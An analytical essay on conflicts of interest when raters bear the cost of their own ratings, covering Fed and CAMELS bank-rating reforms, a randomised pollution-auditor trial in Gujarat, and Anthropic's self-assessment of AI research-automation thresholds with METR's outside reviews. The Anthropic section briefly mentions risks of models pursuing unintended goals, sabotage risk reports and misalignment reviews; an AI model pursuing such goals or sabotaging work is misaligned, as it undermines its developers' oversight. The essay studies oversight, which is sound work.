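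*Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* (Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Fed staff to the governors, sets out the effects of the change. Of 36 companies, 17 did not count as well managed under the old rule, and the change would reduce that number to ten. Only three of the seven companies that changed status would gain the full legal benefits, because the others still had a bank that was not well managed. *Fed's new LFI regime most lenient since 2020* reports that the new rule was set to produce the smallest proportion of failing companies since at least 2020.

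The staff argued that the old label misdescribed sound companies. The vast majority of large institutions had enough capital, sound liquidity and good assets, yet 47% were labeled not well managed. None of the Fed's other rating systems let one component decide the overall result. The staff acknowledged that companies would have less reason to fix a single deficiency and might therefore take more risks, but expected supervisors to keep pressing them to fix deficiencies.

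Michael Barr, a former head of supervision at the Fed, dissented. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) gave the example of a company that would now count as well managed despite material weaknesses in capital and a Deficient-1 for governance. He also thought the change was unlawful, because the statute requires a satisfactory management rating if supervisors give one. The Fed holds that none of the three grades is a management rating, since each covers a different aspect of management. Barr replied that the governance grade plainly is one.

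### Telling a corrected threshold from a lowered one

The benefit to banks does not settle whether the Fed was right. Correcting a threshold that is too strict will always help the companies that were failing it, and those companies have the most reason to notice the mistake. The Fed also had a reasonable argument that the change was consistent with its other ratings.

However, good capital and liquidity are weak evidence that a company with deficient governance is well managed, because supervisors grade governance separately. Better evidence would come from companies that had exactly one Deficient-1 under the old rule. If they later got into trouble no more often than companies with none, the old label was probably too harsh. The staff's memo mentions the staff's view of such companies' strength but doesn't make this comparison. Critics cited failed companies that would have counted as well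 managed under the new rule, but they would also need to count the companies with one deficiency that survived. With only 36 companies and few failures, even a careful comparison might be inconclusive.

The new definition can also correct mistakes in only one direction, because it can only move companies from "not well managed" to "well managed". Barr preferred an alternative that the Fed had discussed, in which supervisors would give each company a single overall grade based on all the evidence. Under that approach, a sound company with one isolated problem could have passed, while a company with several weaknesses that were serious in combination could still have failed. On the available evidence, the Fed had a plausible reason for lowering the threshold but did not show that the old one was wrong.

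Examiners may now give a Deficient-1 more readily, since a single one has milder consequences for a company. But nearly half of the companies failed under the old rule, so any earlier reluctance to give one can't have been overwhelming.

### Changes to CAMELS in 2026

In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates bank supervisors, proposed the first comprehensive revision in 30 years of CAMELS, the system supervisors use to rate banks. The proposal would remove the special weight that management now has in a bank's overall rating and require a "material financial risk" before examiners could assign certain management ratings, according to Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026). The council wanted examiners to focus less on policies, procedures and paperwork.

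The rotation study supports part of this argument, because state and federal examiners differed most over management. A narrower test could make their ratings more consistent. But Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argued that less scrutiny of management would hide early signs of trouble. Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026) reports a related criticism, that examiners would have to wait for financial damage, a lagging indicator, instead of looking ahead.

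Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposed CAMELS rule did not define "material financial risk", according to *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026). Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that the industry also pressed for stricter limits on downgrades and possibly for dropping the management rating. The institutions that bear the cost of a low rating were therefore asking for a higher standard of proof before anyone could downgrade them.

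The council adopted a final version on 4 December 2026. According to FFIEC (2026), this version keeps the basic structure and focuses the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. The council can only recommend the new system to its member agencies. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, expects to issue its own proposal shortly and that its examiners will use the old system until the office adopts the changes.

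If agencies adopt the revision, ratings may improve without any change in the banks, and outsiders will find this hard to detect because the ratings are secret. The comment letters that Morgan Lewis reviewed included a suggestion to publish each bank's overall rating after 90 or 180 days. Investors and researchers could then compare the ratings with what later happened to the banks, but publishing a poor rating might cause depositors to leave and give examiners a new reason to avoid giving one.

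## A randomised trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

State and federal supervisors graded the same banks differently, but researchers had no direct measurement of how sound each bank was. Factory pollution is easier to check, because a second person can visit the same chimney a few days later and take another sample. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 factories, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

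### Auditors hired by the factories

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because the state's own inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Highly polluting factories had to hire a certified audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor was the rater and the factory was the cost-bearer. If a reading exceeded the legal limit, the board could fine the factory, close it or have its electricity cut off. In the year before the trial, about one factory in ten had its utilities disconnected at least once.

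Like credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate, auditors risked losing customers if they were strict. As safeguards, the scheme barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most were textile factories, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped some of the samples. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board reviewed them mostly as a formality.

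### The new rules

For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Each treated factory had to accept an auditor assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.

Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings at these factories. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and sampled the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

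Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest example is particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges re-measured, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

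This clustering is suspicious because nothing about a boiler changes at 150 milligrams. If pollution varies smoothly from factory to factory, honest readings should be about as common just above the limit as just below it. An auditor who wants to help a factory has to report a reading under the limit, but a very low one might attract attention, so the safest number to invent is slightly below the limit.

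The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. This rules out two innocent explanations for the auditors' readings, that factories cleaned their emissions only enough to comply because going further costs money, or that the government set the limit at a level most factories could barely meet. Some factories were also much cleaner than their auditors reported. Those auditors were inventing numbers rather than slightly lowering real ones, presumably because writing down a routine pass cost less than measuring.

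A cluster is therefore a good reason to re-measure, though it does not prove distortion by itself. Clusters appear only where an obligation starts at a specific threshold. A bank's capital requirement rises smoothly with its estimated probability of default, so a bank could lower all its estimates without creating a cluster.

The pattern held across the eight air and water pollutants that Duflo and colleagues analysed. The table gives approximate shares calculated from their estimates.

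| Readings for all pollutants | Old rules, auditors | Old rules, re-measured | New rules, auditors | New rules, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| At or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules reduced this share by 81%, to about 5%. On average, auditors under the old rules reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a gap of that size is about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. The new rules removed nearly 70% of the average gap.

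Factories knew when the auditors were coming but not when the colleges were, so some may have run their pollution controls harder on audit days. That could explain part of the gap under the old rules. But treated factories also knew their audit dates, and the gap mostly disappeared among them.

Better auditors might also have volunteered for the new scheme, so Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the reports, because the firm's skill and honesty were the same in both cases.

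### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated factories. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that helped run the trial, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. The improvement was mainly in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

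The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. This fits the way the board punished violations, which left factories slightly over the limit with little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

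The estimate also depends on a few control factories with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued against capping because those factories had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air, but called these figures far from definitive.

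### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, and the trial was too small to test each part separately. They argued that the parts support one another. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but not supervised could go on inventing readings. Re-measurement would help less if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency.

The bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at treated factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, relative to the trend and to the other factories. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, since something else could have changed at the same time.

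Italy offers a test of random selection without the other changes made in the Gujarat trial. A 2011 law replaced town councils' choice of municipal auditors with a public lottery. Before the reform, councils reappointed 57% of their auditors, and afterwards only 0.3% returned to the same town. The law took effect as each auditor's term expired, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

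Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that towns reported smaller budget surpluses under the new system. They concluded that auditors had become more truthful, partly because towns' accounts in central and southern Italy also showed fewer statistical signs of manipulation. By contrast, Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that surpluses and debt repayments improved, largely because towns became better at raising taxes. The improvement was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by local politicians.

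Both studies attribute their results to the auditors' independence, although the reported figures got worse in one and better in the other. Independent auditors could plausibly cause either result, by exposing deficits or by pushing mayors to fix them. In Gujarat, the colleges' samples made it possible to separate changes in the reports from changes in pollution. Italy had no equivalent second measurement, so its reported budgets are harder to interpret.

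### Adoption in India

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. According to J-PAL, the pollution board's software has assigned auditors at random since March of that year, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require auditors' work to be double-checked, but it does not mention the accuracy bonus.

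Later results are less encouraging. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, examined audit reports on 26 industrial sites from 2017 to 2019. Only six reports calculated the site's total air pollution, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some readings did not match the board's own inspections or the sites' continuous monitors. The state replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not totals, which fairly answers part of the criticism. The chapter does not report whether the mismatches favoured the factories, so it is better evidence of careless work than of a return to false reports of compliance.

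The board may also have been too busy to follow up. Between 2008 and 2020, the number of industrial permits it oversaw under three environmental laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it collected rose by only a quarter. In the trial, researchers did much of the supervision that an overstretched regulator would otherwise have to do.

Odisha, another Indian state, introduced a similar arrangement for medium-risk factories. Under the Odisha State Pollution Control Board's *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017), factories pay the auditors' fees to the board, which chooses the auditors at random and pays them. Auditors who file false reports risk blacklisting, but the circular does not require routine re-measurement. It also exempts most of these factories from ordinary inspections, so the board has one less way to catch a false report.

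National rules followed on 29 August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) required random assignment of auditors but left fees to later guidelines. Under the rules, auditors' duties also include audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is unclear how far owners can still choose their auditors. Each of these governments has adopted parts of the package, but none has repeated the experiment to see whether those parts work without the rest.

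### Random inspections were less effective

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat on the board's own inspections. They doubled the inspection rate at some factories and required the board to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose itself.

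The board had been concentrating its inspections on the factories it expected to pollute most. Half of all factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers estimated that the inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the board's information was poor.

This doesn't contradict the audit trial. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing their own auditors, and they had a reason to prefer lenient ones. When inspections were random, the board couldn't choose which sites to visit, although it wanted to find serious polluters and had some idea where they were. A regulator can therefore use its judgement about which sites need attention and still assign auditors at random.

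### Hazards that are harder to measure

The trial depended on cheap, repeatable measurements. The auditors and the colleges used the same methods on the same chimneys and drains, and the main comparison covered 1,118 pairs of readings. Suppose an auditor understates a hazard by 0.3 units on average, and two honest measurements typically differ by 1 unit by chance. It would take about 44 pairs for the expected gap to be twice its standard error (a measure of random error). A regulator can collect that many from factories, but not for an earthquake estimate at a single nuclear plant or for AI models released twice a year. In those cases, the regulator would need a more precise test or access to the records behind the original rating.

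The limit also has to be clearly defined. An auditor in Gujarat could invent a reading but could not dispute what 150 milligrams meant. AI developers define capability thresholds in words, so two raters may agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold.

Random assignment also requires enough competent auditors. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered than the trial could use. In specialised fields, the best experts may be few and may already have ties to the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding these experts could leave too few qualified auditors, while including them without safeguards creates conflicts of interest. Vannutelli found that random selection in Italy worked better where the auditors had more expertise, so choosing randomly among weak candidates may achieve little. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning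 auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment should not depend on an audit's result, and that auditors disclose their financial ties. These rules are sensible, but a company that can choose a different auditor next year can reward leniency without tying a fee to a result. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or paying them from a central fund, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

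The accuracy bonus may be the hardest part to apply elsewhere. It worked in Gujarat because the colleges' readings were a good measure of the real pollution. If the second measurement is also a judgement, a bonus for matching it rewards auditors for guessing the checker's conclusion, which they could do without examining the hazard carefully.

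## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, 2025–2026

Anthropic itself, rather than an outside auditor, decides whether a new Claude model has reached one of the company's danger thresholds. One set of thresholds concerns AI that can do AI research. If models take over enough of that work, each generation could help build the next, and their abilities might grow faster than anyone can assess the risks. Anthropic both assigns the rating and bears the costs that follow from it, as Chubu Electric did at Hamaoka. For more than two years, Anthropic's policy also implied that a high enough rating could oblige it to stop developing models.

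### The policy before 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Under the policy, if a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 required stronger defences than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later, as it recalled when announcing version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

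If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic was supposed to pause development and deployment, but a footnote contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

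Two thresholds covered AI research:

- AI R&D-4 meant that a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing unintended goals to acceptable levels.
- AI R&D-5 was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic took to mean fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop thieves with the resources of a state.

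The two ratings carried very different obligations. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security by mid-2025, so reaching the first threshold would have required little more than writing a long document. Nobody at the company knew how to meet the requirement attached to the second without slowing down drastically.

### The precautionary move to level 3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The rating was precautionary. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon, but it could no longer make a good case for ruling this out. Later evidence has not settled whether the rating was necessary. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

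The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give itself a rating that carries burdensome obligations without proof. But Anthropic could meet these obligations, and it had recently reduced them. On 14 May, eight days before the release, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights.

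Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic, later gave a reasonable explanation for this change. He wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant, and that stopping skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. If nobody could meet the standard, it probably did need rewriting. But Anthropic reduced the obligation just before it assigned the level, so the episode is weaker evidence than it first appears that the company was willing to accept a burdensome obligation.

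### How Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. One team tested the model and wrote a report, another criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, explains how they reached it.

Anthropic had built tests of AI research skills to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher, but passing did not prove that it could. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. One task was to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic had set the threshold for that task at a 300-fold speedup, equivalent to about 40 hours of an expert's work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental software around it. Anthropic concluded that the tests were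 no longer useful for ruling anything out and planned to drop them.

That conclusion was reasonable, since a researcher's job also involves choosing problems and managing vague projects for weeks. The tests were a poor match for the thresholds in other ways too. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems, just short of the 22.5 Anthropic had set for a lower checkpoint.

The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already serve as one.

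Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Afterward, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could meet the threshold. It said the five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

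Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone", called the case for the low rating more tenuous than for any earlier model, and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. It also published the kind of sabotage risk report that AI R&D-4 would have required. It had promised to do this for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report in March.

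In the decision model, *C* was close to zero because Anthropic already had the security and was writing the document anyway. A higher rating might still have embarrassed Anthropic or drawn attention to the threshold above it, whose obligations were much more expensive. But the formal obligation gave Anthropic little reason to under-rate this model.

### METR's criticisms of the survey

Anthropic also relied on the survey in its first regular risk report, which concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material including the survey questions, agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate.

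The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the probability at 49% and someone who put it at 1% had to tick the same box, although a 49% chance would be alarming. METR also doubted that people can judge such questions accurately. In an earlier trial that it ran, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. (They were using tools from early 2025, so the result may not apply to newer models, but it shows how wrong people can be about their own work.)

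The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out. In the table with the most important question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording a minor problem, along with the small sample and the decision to follow up only with people whose answers implied higher risk.

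Following up only with people who gave one answer can bias a survey even if every conversation is honest. Suppose that four of the 16 respondents think replacement is likely, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. One of the four ticks "unlikely" and three of the other twelve tick "likely", which makes six "likely" answers. If Anthropic talks to those six, three correct themselves. The follow-up catches every mistake that raised the apparent risk but misses the one that lowered it, so the final count is three instead of four. METR saw only summaries of the real conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

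One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR therefore objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, fifteen people had put the probability below 50% and one had not said. The reviewers expected Anthropic to correct this and treated it as corrected in their updated review.

METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. If AI carried out every experiment and analysis while people chose only the general direction, no model would have fully replaced a researcher, but progress could still become much faster.

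It accepted the low estimate for Opus 4.6 mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had measured the model's limits, and months of public use had produced no credible account of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. This second measurement supports Anthropic's conclusion but not the method used to reach it.

Anthropic could veto the review as well as redact it. It redacted nothing, and the published criticism is fairly severe, so there is no sign that it misused either power in this case. But a veto makes any collection of published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't know whether a harsher one was vetoed. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

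### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began arguing for a major revision of its policy the next month, and led that work. When Anthropic published the revision in February 2026, he wrote that the old policy had put "distortive pressures" on the company's risk assessment.

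Karnofsky's explanation closely matches the theory of under-rating. Leaders at Anthropic thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach either AI R&D-5 or a higher biological threshold within two years. The policy would then have required security against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thought the public would gain little from it. He felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call.

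Karnofsky volunteered this testimony, whereas investigators had to demand similar evidence at Davis-Besse and Hamaoka. But he was arguing for a change he had sought for a year, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's harms. He is also married to Anthropic's president, which gives him an interest in the company's reputation. This perhaps makes his assurance about its decisions weaker evidence than his admission of pressure. He published no emails or draft ratings that would let outsiders check either statement.

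The thresholds he named were the ones with severe obligations. His account is therefore good evidence of a motive to under-rate future models, but it doesn't explain the survey, which concerned the threshold below them, where the obligations were lighter.

Anthropic did make one danger threshold harder to reach in its biological tests for Opus 4.6. In one trial, experts used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously regarded an average below 4.5 as an important sign of danger. After consulting experts, it lowered that figure to 1.8, reasoning that even a few errors would stop someone in a real laboratory. Groups using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, too many to meet either threshold, so the change did not affect this rating.

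### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, about three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. The new version both loosened the link between ratings and obligations and redefined the research thresholds.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model can replace an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
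| A model can fit two years of progress into one | At least ASL-4 security | Anthropic pursues the relevant goals in its public roadmap |
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Security against state-level theft | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Regular assessment of overall risk | None | A risk report every three to six months |

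The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other work. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, so the revision weakened only its promises about what it would do later.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead. It had also found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, because its tests could not show whether risks were low or high. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND, in a report, describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

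Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 shortly after predicting that models would soon cross it. Although the timing looks suspicious, the removal spared it little immediate work, because it was already publishing the required report regardless of the rating. However, Anthropic no longer promises to produce that report when a model reaches that level of capability. Williams and Freund note that its regular risk reports may include some of the same analysis.

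### Whether loosening the link makes a rater more candid

In the decision model, reducing *C* lowers the probability threshold above which a rater prefers the high level. Karnofsky similarly thought people would find it easier to write an honest risk report if no conclusion in it could force the company to take a drastic step that its leaders considered pointless.

Williams and Freund compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept its promise to pause and followed it, but would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but would then have had a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which Williams and Freund preferred and Anthropic did. They first reacted negatively to the new policy, particularly to the loss of the pause, but became more positive after studying it. They had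 already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

If they were right about that, the old obligation offered very little protection at the highest thresholds and made it harder to admit that a model had reached one. This is a strong argument for loosening the link between ratings and obligations, but it applies only to obligations that a rater would not carry out, and ASL-3 was different. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not have become as resistant to misuse without something very similar.

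One argument against the revision is that a high rating would now have less effect. A pause would have been a credible and expensive sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Williams and Freund expect less reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

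Some critics objected more strongly, saying that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They argued that Anthropic was never committed to the policy if it could rewrite it once it became burdensome. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions to such a new kind of policy, and that the escape clause had been there from early on. The disagreement is partly about trust, and a more candid rating cannot settle it, because outsiders also need a reason to think that Anthropic will act on what it admits.

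Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting someone else assign the rating. Gujarat kept its pollution limits and penalties but changed who chose and paid the auditors. Version 3.0 provided for outside reviews of risk reports but required them only for very capable models, and only if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky said this was because few organisations have the necessary expertise and no close ties to Anthropic or its staff. Williams and Freund replied that the company could do more to help such organisations develop, and that in the meantime it would be "grading its own homework".

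### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic later revised its policy again. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. The new test was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. The report covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. It judged that it had not reached the doubling threshold but was "less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One reason for the lower confidence was that its best task-based tests had become too easy (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern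 the company, could have requested an outside review but did not.

However, an outside evaluator saw a private version, and its wording differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private report, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

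METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but readers could reasonably have inferred a clear margin below the threshold when there was hardly any.

A single figure just under a limit is not evidence of manipulation in the way that hundreds of Gujarat's pollution readings were. Anthropic's staff also wrote down the uncomfortable possibility in the private report. If pressure affected anything here, it was probably which parts of the assessment reached the public.

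### METR's estimate in November

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had given METR extensive access, including training data on its unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. The researchers estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

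The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), applied this work to the August rating. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her reading of the assessment and the policy that the models had crossed the threshold.

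The terms of access had improved since the spring. As late as October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

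That reason is plausible, and publishing such details might increase the danger. But the redactions force outsiders to trust the second measurement instead of checking it. To Anthropic's credit, it let METR publish a conclusion less comfortable than its own.

Whether the August rating was too low depends partly on the standard of proof. If the uncertainty in METR's range is symmetrical in percentage terms, its midpoint is just under 2, and there is slightly less than an even chance that the true figure is above 2. The estimate is for October, so the July figure may have been somewhat lower. A rater could honestly say the threshold was not met if the standard is "more likely than not", but would have to say it was met under the precautionary standard Anthropic used in May 2025, which treats a threshold as met unless someone can rule it out.

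The definition also leaves room for disagreement. Under version 3.0, the threshold was met if a model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled, and AI is responsible for 70% of the increase while extra computing power and staff explain the rest. The company's pace has then reached the threshold, but AI alone has made progress only 1.7 times as fast, which falls short. The choice of baseline can make the threshold easier to reach. If the pace in METR's comparison period was already 1.3 times the 2018–2024 average, a doubling since then makes it 2.6 times that average. Each reading is defensible, so someone who wanted a particular rating could choose among them without disputing the data.

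### The declaration of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. Under the policy at the time, either an observed or an expected acceleration was enough. Anthropic said it based its statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

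This was another precautionary rating. Its wording did not directly contradict the August report, because Anthropic did not say that its July models had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic gave itself the higher rating nine months after reducing the obligation attached to it, which is what supporters of a looser link between ratings and obligations would have hoped for. Under the policy in force at the start of the year, admitting that AI was doubling the pace of progress would have required security against state-level theft, and possibly a pause. Version 3.0 required only that Anthropic pursue the goals in its roadmap.

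However, several other things changed in those nine months. The models became much more capable, which could explain a higher rating under any policy. Anthropic also revised the threshold at least twice, so its November rating used a different test from the one it asked 16 employees about in February. METR had just published an outside estimate close to two, which would have made a confident denial hard to defend. Anthropic also made the announcement in a share-offering document, and investors can sue over misleading statements in such documents. In the decision model, that raises *F*, the penalty for understating a hazard.

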